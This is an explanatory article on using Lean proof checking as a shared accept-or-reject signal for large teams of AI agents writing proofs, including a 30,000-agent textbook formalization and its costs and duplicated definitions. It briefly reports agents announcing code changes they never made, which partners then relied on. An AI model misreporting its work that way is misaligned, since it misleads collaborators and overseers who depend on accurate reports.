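# Formal verification as a coordination signal for teams of AI agents

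## What a proof checker decides and why agents are hard to coordinate

A proof checker is a program that takes a mathematical statement and a proposed proof, both in a formal language, and either accepts or rejects the proof. Mathematicians and software engineers have long used such programs to rule out mistakes in arguments too long or intricate for a human referee. In 2026, research groups had teams of AI agents, in some cases a thousand or more, write one large proof together, and used the checker's verdict to help decide whose work entered the shared project.

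### Statements, proofs and the kernel

A formal proof includes the steps that a journal proof leaves for a trained reader to fill in. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This checking takes so many small steps that people leave it to software called a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular with mathematicians, and most of the large agent projects use it.

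A theorem in Lean has two parts. Before the sign `:=` stand a name and the statement, which is the claim itself. After it comes the proof. Here is a very small theorem, that adding a natural number n to zero gives n:

```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by simp
```

`simp` is a tactic, a command that builds a proof. It simplifies the claim using facts already in the library. Here it succeeds, so Lean accepts the theorem without an error or warning. According to the Lean reference manual, the usual editor shows a blue double check mark beside the theorem.

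Now the same statement with a bad proof:

```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by rfl
```

*The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) explains for programmers that the tactic `rfl` proves an equation when its two sides become identical once Lean unfolds their definitions. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so it cannot compute `0 + n` while `n` is unknown. It therefore rejects `rfl` as a proof of `0 + n = n`, with an error that the two sides are not equal by definition. The equation is still true, because a rejection applies only to the submitted proof, and another attempt may succeed.

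The third version has no proof at all:

```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by sorry
```

The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. The file compiles, Lean prints the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'", and other theorems can already cite `zero_plus` as if someone had proved it. This is convenient for planning but dangerous if anyone forgets about it, because `sorry` closes any goal, even a false one. Abramov, for example, uses it to "prove" that 2 = 3.

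Tactics such as `simp` are complicated programs, and users write new ones all the time, but nobody needs to trust them because a much smaller program, the kernel, checks their output. That output is a proof term, a full record of the logical steps. The handbook *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the proof term to a certificate in cryptography. A human, a tactic or an AI may produce it by any method, and a small trusted checker decides whether it is valid. In *Verified Collaboration*, de Moura (2025) argues that this matters socially as much as technically: "You don't need to trust me to use my proofs." The kernel itself can have bugs, so Lean also ships with independently written kernels that can check the same proof again.

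Lean accepts a proof relative to some axioms, which are statements it takes without proof. Three are standard, including a version of the axiom of choice. Users can add others, even false ones. Abramov declares 2 = 3 as an axiom and derives 2 + 2 = 6 from it, and Lean accepts the proof. According to the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual, `sorry` also works through an axiom, named `sorryAx`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems, so it reveals unfinished work in the theorem or in anything it relies on. The command is important for a team because the blue check mark appears even when a theorem cites another that still contains `sorry`. An agent that looks only at its own file can therefore see a check mark on a theorem that depends on a colleague's unfinished proof.

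Lean can establish that a formal statement has a proof, but no command can establish that the statement expresses what its writer meant. The terms in a statement mean whatever their definitions make them mean, and a wrong definition can still compile.

Most projects build on Mathlib, Lean's community library, rather than write all their definitions from scratch. By Hales's count, Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code. A proof that needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality cites it from there. Even after the kernel accepts a theorem's proof, a maintainer must accept the contribution before the theorem enters Mathlib. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 60 reviewers, 28 of whom are maintainers.

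Formalization is the translation of ordinary mathematics into statements and proofs that a checker can read. Doing this by hand is slow. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. AI has reduced the effort. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) recalls that in February 2026, having a language model formalize a research paper was far from trivial and produced very poor code. Nine months later, it took far less effort and the results were far better.

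### What goes wrong when many agents share a project

An AI agent here is a language model that works in a loop: it reasons about its task, takes an action such as editing a file or running a command, reads the result and continues from there. Such agents were developed largely for programming, and *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) points out that, to an engineer, a formalization is just a code repository that has to build without errors. An agent can therefore read Lean's error messages as it would any other result and use them in its next step.

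A single agent takes too long and has limited working memory. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports that one session cannot reliably hold the source papers, the current library, the state of the proof and the intended theorem at once. A new session also has no access to earlier conversations, so the project described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) kept the proof state, the open tasks and the review decisions in the shared repository, where each new session could read them.

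A larger team of agents can do more work and hold more in memory, but it also faces what Gloeckle and colleagues call the coordination problem, which is how to organize a large swarm of agents so that it makes consistent progress on a shared project.

Duplicated work is the easiest coordination problem to measure. In the experiments of *Before the Pull Request* (2026), 78% of the work done by a team of coding agents repeated a teammate's task. When the agents recorded their claims and actions in a shared log, duplication fell to zero and useful output more than tripled. So a good part of the waste came from agents not knowing what the others were doing, and the log fixed that without a proof checker.

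Lost project state is harder to fix because it gets worse as the project grows. Martin (2026) writes in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that Anthropic's Claude models failed in their first attempt at a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), a study of coding tools that hand parts of a job to helper agents, describes a smaller version of the problem, in which a replacement helper starts over because it inherits no useful progress from its predecessor.

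Agents can also write definitions that do not fit together. In one case from the same study, the tool Kimi Code had to reconstruct a Python library and gave the code and the tests to separate helpers without fully describing the interface between them. The first joint test run produced nine failures, which the main agent had to sort out. Mathematics has more opportunities for such mismatches, because two agents can each define the same object sensibly and still produce theorems that cannot be used together. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a project that had to guard against incompatible interfaces and conflicting versions of the same result.

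Version control, the software that records and merges changes to shared files, catches only some of the conflicts between agents' changes. It detects when two agents alter the same lines. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined a sample of 601 pairs of simultaneous changes from the same kind of agent and found textual conflicts in 119. But changes to different files can contradict each other and still merge without warning.

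The most damaging errors are probably those that agents inherit from one another. An agent that builds on a false lemma may do a great deal of careful but worthless work before anyone notices. *AECP* (2026), a paper on communication between coding agents, cites an earlier benchmark in which one recurring failure is that an agent announces a change and never makes it, while its partner carries on as though the change were in place. The partner had received the message, but it was false, so more messages would not have helped. Gloeckle and colleagues found a similar problem in mathematics, where a placeholder stood in for a real definition. Once an agent had put in the true definition, the proofs that relied on the placeholder needed rework too.

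*Prove2Me* (2026), which presents a platform for collaborative formalization, argues that writing out a large proof with `sorry` in place of the missing steps and telling agents to fill them in does not scale. A change to one lemma forces Lean to recompile every file that depends on it, and agents that edit the same files interfere with each other because their contributions are interdependent.

### Sharp and blunt signals

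A coordination signal is information that all the agents can see and use to decide what to build on, what to redo and what to attempt next. Examples include a note that a task is taken, a progress report and a reviewer's comment.

A coordination signal is sharp when it has exactly two values, is the same for every agent, and does not depend on who did the work. A progress report such as "mostly done" meets none of these conditions, because it is a matter of degree, two readers may interpret it differently, and its reliability depends on who wrote it. A reviewer's approval can have two values, but a second reviewer might have decided differently.

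Any agent that runs the same version of Lean on the same files with the same libraries should get the same verdict, regardless of who wrote the proof. However, a file that uses `sorry` in place of a proof still compiles with a warning, so a project has to decide how to count such files and enforce that decision. In the MIP* = RE project, the standing instructions required every agent to check each file it had edited and then search it for `sorry` and added axioms, so a file that compiled with a `sorry` warning counted as a failure.

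### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Human mathematicians relied on this signal before AI agents did. The best-documented case began on 5 December 2020, when Peter Scholze publicly challenged the Lean community to verify a theorem about "liquid vector spaces", the technical core of a new approach to analysis he developed with Dustin Clausen. Scholze still had doubts about the proof and suspected that nobody else had dared to go through the details. Making the challenge public was partly the idea of Johan Commelin, who went on to lead the project. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Commelin feared spending two years on the verification only to find that other mathematicians didn't care.

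The work was finished on 14 July 2022. In the talk *Breaking the one-mind-barrier*, Commelin (2022) said that about 15 people had contributed and that they did not need to understand the big picture. Commelin's own attempts to understand the pen-and-paper proof had all "failed dramatically".

Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, explain how a group can finish a proof that its own leader could not follow on paper. The team wrote down the statements it needed before it had proofs of them. An early line of the code reads:

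```lean
instance : abelian (Condensed Ab) := sorry
```

This asserts that certain objects, called condensed abelian groups, form an abelian category. Once it was stated in Lean, with `sorry` marking the missing proof, everyone on the project could use it. Someone could later split the proof into smaller statements, each with its own `sorry`, and specialists could prove these one at a time while Lean tracked which results depended on which. After Lean has checked a proof, Commelin and Topaz write, it keeps "only one bit of information: that the proof is valid." Later theorems can use the statement but not the details of its proof, so a contributor could replace one valid proof with another without affecting anyone else's work.

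Midway through, the team had to change the definition of a central construction, the Ext groups, so that it applied to a wider class of objects. Lean flagged each proof that broke, and results that used only the construction's stated properties were supposed to need no changes. Commelin acknowledges in his slides that some of the large rewrites were still painful.

Lean's pass-or-fail result also did not show whether the definitions meant what mathematicians intended. Commelin and Topaz remark that an evil contributor could have defined Ext to be zero everywhere, which would have made the final theorem trivially true, and Lean would have accepted it. Few outsiders were going to read all of the several thousand definitions beneath that theorem, so the team added a folder of short examples showing that the main objects behave as mathematicians expect. Commelin and Topaz thought innocent mistakes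 of this kind were quite rare in practice, because an honest human who writes a formal proof still has a mental picture of the objects in it. This reasoning does not obviously apply to AI agents. The Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as proofs written to deceive, and recommends its strictest check for both.

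## Why an accept-or-reject verdict lets agents combine their work

The people who formalized Scholze's theorem built on one another's statements without reading the proofs. They could do this because of an elementary rule of logic, which takes two lines in Lean: if B follows from A, and C follows from B, then C follows from A.

```lean
theorem joined {A B C : Prop} (f : A → B) (g : B → C) : A → C :=
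  fun a => g (f a)
```

Here `f` is a proof of B from A, which Lean treats as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Likewise, `g` turns a proof of B into a proof of C. Lean joins them by applying `f` and then `g`, and the kernel only has to check that `f` produces exactly what `g` takes in. So one agent can write `f` and another `g` without exchanging a message, as long as both have the same statement of B.

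### Statements as contracts

*VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns one agent to each function in a C program. Each function has what programmers call a contract, which consists of a precondition that its caller must meet and a postcondition that the function guarantees in return. In the paper's running example, `swap` exchanges two elements of an array, and `reverse` calls it repeatedly to reverse the array. The verifier checks that `reverse` always gives `swap` two valid positions, then assumes that the two elements change places, without checking the code of `swap`. In mathematics, a theorem's hypotheses correspond to the precondition and its conclusion to the postcondition.

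The agent for `reverse` can even start before anyone has verified `swap`, by assuming a contract for it. Waiting limits how much a team gains from adding agents. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to teams of AI agents. If agents can do a share q of the work in parallel, N of them finish at most 1/((1 − q) + q/N) times as fast as one. If q is one half, a team of any size is at most twice as fast as one agent. Writing down the lemmas in advance raises q, because agents can start on one lemma before another is proved.

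But agents can avoid talking only while the contracts are right. Suppose the agent for `reverse` writes a contract that guarantees nothing about the result. The verifier accepts it, since any program meets it, and the problem appears only when a caller needs to know that its array is now reversed. Or suppose the contract for `swap` requires that its first position never come before its second. The code works without this precondition, but `reverse` cannot satisfy it. Lin and colleagues point out that repairs to contracts can spread. A stronger guarantee from `reverse` may require a stronger guarantee from `swap`, and a stronger precondition on `reverse` becomes a new obligation for every function that calls it. The agents then have to negotiate, so *VERDICT* includes a message system for requesting these changes.

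*Prove2Me* applies the same idea to mathematics. A proof on the platform may import theorems that nobody has proved yet. One such proof concerns the Sensitivity Conjecture, a result about large subgraphs of a hypercube that Hao Huang proved in 2019. It derives the conjecture from three lemmas and a small auxiliary fact. Once the platform accepts this derivation, the conjecture counts as proved as soon as all the imported statements are proved. An agent can work on any of these statements without downloading the main theorem. Nobody can edit a statement after submission, because a later change could break the match between what one agent proved and what another assumed.

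A set of individually accepted proofs may still not prove the whole result. If one agent proves A from B and another proves B from A, both proofs pass, but nobody has established either statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team dealt with this after its agents had proved 29,511 theorems on *Prove2Me*, each checked only against the statements it imports. The team recompiled everything outside the platform. It confirmed that each proof matched its statement and used no axioms beyond Lean's standard three and the declared imports, and that the dependency graph had no cycles and no unproved dependencies.

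### The author's reliability and the cost of checking

Whether a proof fits its contract does not depend on who wrote it. By contrast, the agents in *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) worked on an open problem about error-correcting codes without a proof checker. Three language models acted as referees, and all three had to approve a claimed solution. Gemini approved three attempts that GPT rejected. Claude returned an error or an unreadable answer in 10 of the 12 cases, and the system recorded each of these as a rejection. The result therefore depended on which model was judging and on whether it returned a readable answer.

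The agents also saved useful facts in a shared library, adding 93 lemmas during the runs. Of these, 24 came from reviews of rejected attempts. One was a reviewer's correction that an equation gives p = 4/9, not 5/8. A later agent that saw this correction without the argument it referred to could mistake it for an established fact about the problem. Agents retrieved 21 of the 24 lemmas, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether these lemmas harmed later attempts. A Lean theorem is less likely to lose its context in this way, because its statement must include any assumption it depends on.

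A verdict that anyone can reproduce is of little use if reproducing it takes as much effort as redoing the work. Ordinary proofs can be hard to check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, Andrew Wiles's proof took months of painstaking work to verify, and two months in, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Dozens of agents took 11 days and about six billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model produces) to write the formal version. A computer with 96 processor cores can compile and check it from scratch in 5 hours and 52 minutes, without any language model.

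Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one because a checker follows steps that someone has already written down. An agent looking for a proof has to choose among a vast number of possible steps, most of which don't lead to a proof, and Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Checking is not always quick, since a short proof may require Lean to carry out a long calculation, but it is usually fast enough to do for every lemma as it arrives. Miranda (2026), in *What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research*, argues that the right thing to look for in any team of agents is a process that "makes model mistakes cheap to detect."

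### Errors in a long proof

A very small error rate becomes a serious problem when a proof has tens of thousands of lemmas. Let ε be the chance that a given lemma is wrong, and n the number of lemmas.

```
expected number of wrong lemmas  =  nε
chance that no lemma is wrong    =  (1 − ε)ⁿ
```

The final proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses about 29,500 lemmas. If nobody had checked them and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, about 30 would be wrong on average, and the chance that all were correct would be less than one in six trillion. For even odds of a flawless proof, the error rate would have to be no higher than about one in 43,000 lemmas.

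The second formula assumes that errors are independent. If several agents share a misconception, their errors cluster, and a flawless proof is somewhat more likely than the formula gives, though the expected number of errors stays the same. The final theorem can also be true even if a lemma is wrong. Wiles eventually closed the gap in his proof with Richard Taylor's help. But someone has to find the gap first, and an agent that relies on the lemma has no reason to look.

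Checking each lemma when it arrives, rather than at the end, keeps a bad proof out of the project before other agents build on it, so the error wastes only the work on that lemma. But the check has to be very good. If a reviewer caught 95% of wrong lemmas and sent them back until the author got them right, about 1.5 wrong lemmas would remain among the 29,500, and the chance of a flawless proof would be only about 23%. With a checker that never accepts a bad proof, the expected number of wrong lemmas is zero, however long the project runs.

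### Many attempts at one lemma

Agents often fail. If each attempt at a lemma succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

```
1 − (1 − p)ᴺ
```

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one. This would hardly be worthwhile if someone had to read all 299 proofs to find a correct one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers per problem from language models and found many problems for which correct answers were present but rare. A majority vote would not select those answers, because they are in the minority.

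Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how well a reviewer can pick out the good attempts. Let τ be the share of good attempts that the reviewer passes and f the share of bad ones. If the team picks at random from whatever has passed, then

```
a  =  τp                  chance that an attempt is good and passes
s  =  τp + f(1 − p)       chance that an attempt passes

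chance of picking a good attempt  =  (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)
```

As N grows, the last factor approaches 1 and the result approaches a/s, the share of passed work that is sound. More attempts cannot raise the result above a/s. If a reviewer passes every good attempt and 5% of bad ones, and the author succeeds 1% of the time, a/s is 0.01/0.0595, or about 17%. The table applies the formula to this author and three reviewers, all of whom pass every good attempt.

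| Attempts | Passes no bad attempts | Passes 1% of bad attempts | Passes 5% of bad attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 31.9% | 16.0% |
| 299 | 95.0% | 50.1% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50.3% | 16.8% |

With few attempts, the reviewers' results hardly differ. After a few hundred, the result depends almost entirely on how many bad attempts the reviewer accepts. For 95% of the accepted work to be sound, the reviewer could accept only about 1 in 1,900 bad attempts.

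If f is zero, a/s equals 1 whatever the value of p, so the author's reliability doesn't affect what an acceptance means. Otherwise, an acceptance is weaker evidence of sound work when the author is less reliable. If the author succeeds 1% of the time, only 17% of the work the reviewer passes is sound. With the same reviewer and an author who succeeds half the time, 95% is sound.

Real reviewers may do worse than this, because weak authors can also make mistakes that are harder to catch. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let language models retry programming problems until their code passed a standard set of tests, then checked that code with a much larger set. The weaker the model, the more often its passing code was wrong. For several models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest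 models. When the researchers penalized a wrong answer four times as much as they rewarded a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. They treat a proof checker as an exception because it is an "oracle verifier" that accepts nothing false. Even if it sometimes rejects a good proof, another attempt can succeed.

Adding more AI judges does not reliably solve the problem either. Iyengar found that about a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges. A majority vote increases the share of wrong answers among those accepted whenever it raises the rate of false acceptances by a larger factor than the rate of true ones. This happened on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

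The figure of 299 attempts is probably too optimistic for real agents, though. It assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some lemmas are beyond a given model. A perfect checker makes it safe to try again without making the next attempt any better. Iyengar tested the equal-chance assumption on mathematics problems that Llama-3-8B, a small language model, solved 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts would have solved 96% of the problems if all had been equally hard, but they solved only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. A second model tended to get stuck on the same problems.

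### What a rejection leaves open

An accepted proof settles the formal statement, but a rejection, like that of `rfl` earlier, rules out only one attempt. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a lemma is false or that it is true and each attempt has a 1% chance of proving it. After k rejections, the probability that the lemma is true is

```
(1 − p)ᵏ / ((1 − p)ᵏ + 1)
```

This gives a 27% chance that the lemma is true after 100 rejections and about 5% after 299. The estimate never reaches zero, and it depends on the agent's guess about its own ability. If the agent's real chance of proving a true lemma is 0.1% per attempt, the lemma is still about 43% likely to be true after 299 failures. Stroebl and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to estimate, after each failure, whether a task is easy or hard.

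To show that a statement is false, an agent needs an accepted proof of its negation. *Prove2Me* lets agents submit these as disproofs. While working on the Sensitivity Conjecture, one agent proposed a derivation that relied on a theorem named `gotsman_linial`, and a second agent disproved that theorem. The first agent then added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected version completed that part of the proof. The disproof was far more useful to the team than another failed attempt would have been. However, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms, such as the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets.

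False lemmas are an especially high risk for teams that write their statements in advance, because Lean accepts proofs that rely on a lemma even when attempts to prove the lemma itself keep failing. Agents in the Fermat project therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it. According to Anthropic, one false lemma still passed review, but before anyone tried to prove it, another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about.

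A rejection also leaves an agent to work out what went wrong. *Maestro* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating proof agents, lists some possibilities: the agent may lack context, the goal may be false, or the plan that led to the goal may be flawed. Each calls for a different response, from retrying with better guidance to abandoning a whole branch of the proof.

A rejection without a reason tells an agent little if the agent already expected to fail. Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is what a fair coin toss reveals. If an attempt has a 1% chance of success, an acceptance carries about 6.6 bits and a rejection about 0.014. In practice Lean also prints error messages, and experiments are needed to measure how much these help.

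### Full approval for the wrong statement

The guarantee covers the formal statement and nothing else. This theorem appears to say that there are infinitely many prime numbers:

```lean
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop := n > 1

theorem infinitely_many_primes : ∀ n, ∃ p, p > n ∧ IsPrime p :=
  fun n => ⟨n + 2, by omega, by unfold IsPrime; omega⟩
```

Lean accepts the theorem because the definition calls every number above 1 prime. Any agent that imports the theorem also imports the wrong definition, even though the proof is valid. Miranda warns of a similar problem in software, where a model can prove a specification that is trivially true. Such mistakes are worse than false lemmas in one respect, because a false lemma never gets a proof.

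Composition does catch some of them. The empty promise about `reverse` passed the verifier but failed as soon as a caller needed it, and a lemma that is too weak fails the same way. This tests whether a statement is strong enough for the next proof, not whether it means what its author intended. If all the agents use the same wrong definition, their proofs may still fit together. No later proof relies on the final theorem, so none can expose a weakness in it, and people have to read its statement and the definitions behind it.

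The calculations so far also assumed that the checker never accepts a bad proof. A bug in the kernel can undermine every lemma at once, whereas a human reviewer's mistakes affect only some of them. In Lean's logic anything follows from a contradiction, so if a bug let an agent prove one, that agent could then prove any statement. Most of the other proofs would probably still be valid, but no one could tell which from Lean's verdict. Anthropic therefore also checked the Fermat proof with nanoda, an independently written kernel. This helps to the extent that nanoda's bugs differ from those in Lean's own kernel.

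### Agreeing on what to build

Agents must agree on a shared statement before they can rely on it. Kiran Gopinathan, a verification researcher, argues in *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* that reaching this agreement is a form of distributed consensus, the problem of getting separate computers to agree on a value. The essay responds to colleagues who expect smarter models to solve coordination within a few months.

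Gopinathan starts with a user who asks a team of agents for an app to track recipes. Call the request P, and let Φ(P) be the set of all programs that would satisfy it. The set is large because the request leaves so much open. Each agent i writes a component φᵢ, and the team succeeds if

```
there is a program φ in Φ(P) such that every φᵢ refines φ
```

All the components have to fit the same reading of the request. For example, if the agent in charge of networking chooses a library, the agent that assembles the app has to organize its code around how that library works.

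Gopinathan then applies two impossibility results. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the rest will agree. Agents seem to meet both conditions, since they read messages after unpredictable delays and sometimes hang on a command that never finishes. A team therefore cannot guarantee both that its software will be right and that its members will ever agree on it. Gopinathan often sees agents stuck in a loop, where one makes a design choice, another reverses it, and the first restores it. A tool that reports which agents are still running can help, because Chandra and Toueg later proved that consensus becomes possible when computers can detect failures, even somewhat unreliably. But a running agent may still make no progress.

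The other result concerns the Byzantine generals problem, which Lamport, Shostak and Pease published in 1982. In this problem, some participants behave arbitrarily and may send false messages. If there are f such participants, the rest can be sure of agreeing only if the group has at least 3f + 1 members in total. Gopinathan counts an agent that has misunderstood the request as one of these faulty participants. On this reading, a team of ten can tolerate at most three agents that have misunderstood.

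Gopinathan writes that tests, static analysis and verification "effectively convert misinterpretations into crash failures". An agent whose work fails such a check has to stop or reconsider instead of spreading its mistake to the others. A proof checker also removes the need to vote on whether a proof is valid, so one valid proof is enough even if every other agent is confused.

The 1985 result still applies, however, because agents can keep disagreeing about which statement to prove. And the check catches only misunderstandings that cause a rejection, so incompatible versions of the same lemma can all pass.

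These theorems are probably less of an obstacle than Gopinathan suggests. They limit what a team can guarantee in the worst case, but a team without that guarantee can still reach agreement nearly every time. The 1985 theorem covers only deterministic procedures, and some randomized procedures reach agreement with probability 1. The 3f + 1 bound applies when participants can misreport what others told them. Lamport and colleagues showed in the same paper that if messages carry signatures nobody can forge, loyal participants can agree however many traitors there are. A shared repository that reliably records who wrote what is fairly close to a system of signed messages.

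Language models also differ from the computers in these theorems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents are not deterministic and that their messages, because they are in ordinary language, can gradually change meaning without any single obvious error. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8*, also thinks the results do not carry over exactly, but that the underlying coordination problems are the same.

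A more practical objection is that a supervisor could make the decisions. Gopinathan replies that whenever the supervisor accepts one agent's design, others may have to redo or discard work that conflicts with it. A supervisor can still coordinate the team despite this lost work, and the team can reduce it by making decisions early. On *Prove2Me*, the person who proposes a project settles its main theorem, definitions and principal lemmas before the agents begin. The agents can still choose the smaller lemmas in between.

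## A textbook formalized by 30,000 agents on one code base

In March 2026, Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta's FAIR lab reported that AI agents had formalized a whole graduate textbook in Lean in one week. All the agents worked in a single repository, so each one depended on what the others had already added. The book was *An Introduction to Algebraic Combinatorics* (Grinberg, 2025), which has more than 500 pages on power series, integer partitions, determinants, symmetric polynomials and related subjects. The agents had little to copy, because Mathlib already contained the book's starting concepts but few of its theorems, and they had no internet access.

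Before the agents began, a language model picked the important definitions and theorems in each chapter as targets, 340 in all. *RepoProver*, the published code of the system, keeps these targets in a list. Agents can read the book's source files but cannot change them, so they cannot make a theorem easier by editing the book.

An earlier design had one agent write every statement and then supervise a helper for each proof. The researchers tried it on a preprint about matrices, but it could not handle anything much longer than a simple paper or a chapter.

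### From a chapter to the main branch

The system used Git, the standard version-control program. The main branch is the version of the project that everyone shares. An agent worked on a copy and then submitted a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into main.

A chapter goes first to a sketcher, an agent that writes all the definitions and theorem statements in Lean and puts `sorry` in place of each proof. Once the sketch is in main, a prover takes one theorem and tries to replace its `sorry` with a proof. If the prover finds that the statement is wrong or that a helper lemma is missing, it can make the repair itself or report the problem. It then submits a pull request, which has to meet four conditions:

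| Condition | What decides |
|---|---|
| The changes merge into main without a conflict | Git |
| The whole project compiles with the changes | Lean |
| The statements match those in the book | Mathematical reviewer, an AI agent |
| Names, documentation and code structure follow the project's conventions | Engineering reviewer, an AI agent |

Each reviewer can approve the work, ask for changes or reject it. A single rejection ends the pull request. After a conflict, a failed build or a request for changes, the prover gets a description of the problem and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

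An approved pull request joins a queue, and the system tests it before merging so that the main branch always compiles. Testing each branch separately would not be enough, because two changes can each compile alone but fail together. For example, one agent might rename a lemma while another cites it by its old name.

Because sketches contain `sorry`, the build has to accept unfinished proofs. A successful build therefore shows only that every statement is well formed and that every finished proof is valid if the unfinished results it relies on are true. Other agents tracked the 340 targets to find out how much was finished.

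The run used one model, Claude 4.5 Opus, so a mathematical reviewer could easily share the author's misreading of the book.

Each prover worked on one file at a time, but some problems involved several files. During the run, the researchers added an issue tracker, which was a folder of short text files describing problems, and agents called maintainers. Each maintainer took one issue and could edit many files to resolve it, in one case 14. Other agents looked for duplicated code and closed issues that were already resolved. Changes to the tracker went through the same two reviews as changes to the proofs.

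### Output and cost

The agents proved all 340 targets. The project grew to about 130,000 lines of Lean in 52 files, with about 5,900 declarations (named items such as definitions and theorems). A typical pull request added around 100 lines and the largest added a few hundred, so reviewers never had to read much at once.

The figure of 30,000 agents counts every agent that ran during the week, including reviewers, and not the number active at one time. The 30,046 runs ended as follows:

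| Outcome | Agents |
|---|---|
| Work merged into main | 3,490 |
| Work approved but never merged | 589 |
| Stopped after too many rounds of review | 976 |
| Stopped after too many turns | 11 |
| No pull request | 14,192 |
| No pull request, reported being blocked | 4,668 |
| Cut off, mostly by a restart | 6,120 |

Reviewers don't submit pull requests, and they probably account for most of the 14,192 agents, nearly half the total, that appear to have achieved nothing. Of the 30,046 agents, 13,602 were reviewers. Among the other 16,444, about 21% got their work into the main branch and 28% reported being blocked.

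Merged work used a fifth of the tokens. More than half went to runs that were cut off, largely because of early technical problems such as an overloaded file system.

The usual figure for the cost, about $100,000, is an estimate. At full price, the 83 billion input tokens and 561 million output tokens would have cost $430,000. The input count is so high because an agent's whole conversation goes back into the model at every turn. If each of T turns adds m tokens, the model reads m × T(T + 1)/2 tokens in total. Caching, which means storing text that the model has already read, makes this cheaper. Gloeckle and colleagues assume that rereading stored text costs a tenth of the normal price and that storing it costs twice the normal price. In units of the normal price of m tokens, an agent's input then costs

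```
without caching:   0.5T² + 0.5T
with caching:      0.05T² + 3.05T
```

The average agent took about 55 turns, so caching would reduce the input cost to about 21%, from $416,000 to $86,000. Output adds $14,000, bringing the estimate to about $100,000, or $200 a page. The true cost could be noticeably different, because the logs did not record how much caching took place and the formula treats all runs as equally long. The researchers think $200 a page is no more than a team of human experts would cost, and that better scheduling and fewer wasted runs could make the work three to ten times cheaper with the same model.

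### Three copies of one definition

Everything in main had compiled, but the chapters did not always fit together. An N-partition is a list of N natural numbers that never increases, such as (5, 3, 3, 0). Agents defined it separately in the chapters on Schur polynomials, symmetric polynomials and the Pieri rules. All three definitions were correct. When the duplication came to light, an agent wrote a shared definition, which temporarily made four. The shared version and one of the originals are essentially these:

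```lean
structure NPartition (N : ℕ) where
  parts : Fin N → ℕ
  antitone : Antitone parts

structure SymmetricFunctions.NPartition (N : ℕ) where
  parts : Fin N → ℕ
  weaklyDecreasing : ∀ i j : Fin N, i ≤ j → parts j ≤ parts i
```

Both definitions describe the same lists, but Lean treats them as different types, so a theorem about one does not apply to the other until someone supplies a conversion. Two of the three chapters switched to the shared definition. The third had about 8,000 lines built on its own version, so the agents proved the two equivalent and left that version in place. *N-Partitions*, the documentation for the shared file, still lists the remaining duplicate. Schur polynomials also have two definitions, according to *The Littlewood-Richardson Rule*, the documentation for another file in the project. The files for those definitions number the columns of a diagram differently,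 one from 0 and the other from 1.

Reviewers could reject a pull request for duplication. The three definitions probably passed review because agents wrote the chapters in parallel, before main contained anything to compare them with.

It is hard to tell how widespread such duplication was. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) looked at places where the textbook relies on one of its earlier results, and found that the Lean code cited that result by name in only 45% of them. But when they inspected 30 missing citations from this project and their own, they found that in 24 cases the proof used a Mathlib theorem instead, which is good practice. The agents independently proved something they could have taken from the project in only four cases.

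### A wrong map with true lemmas

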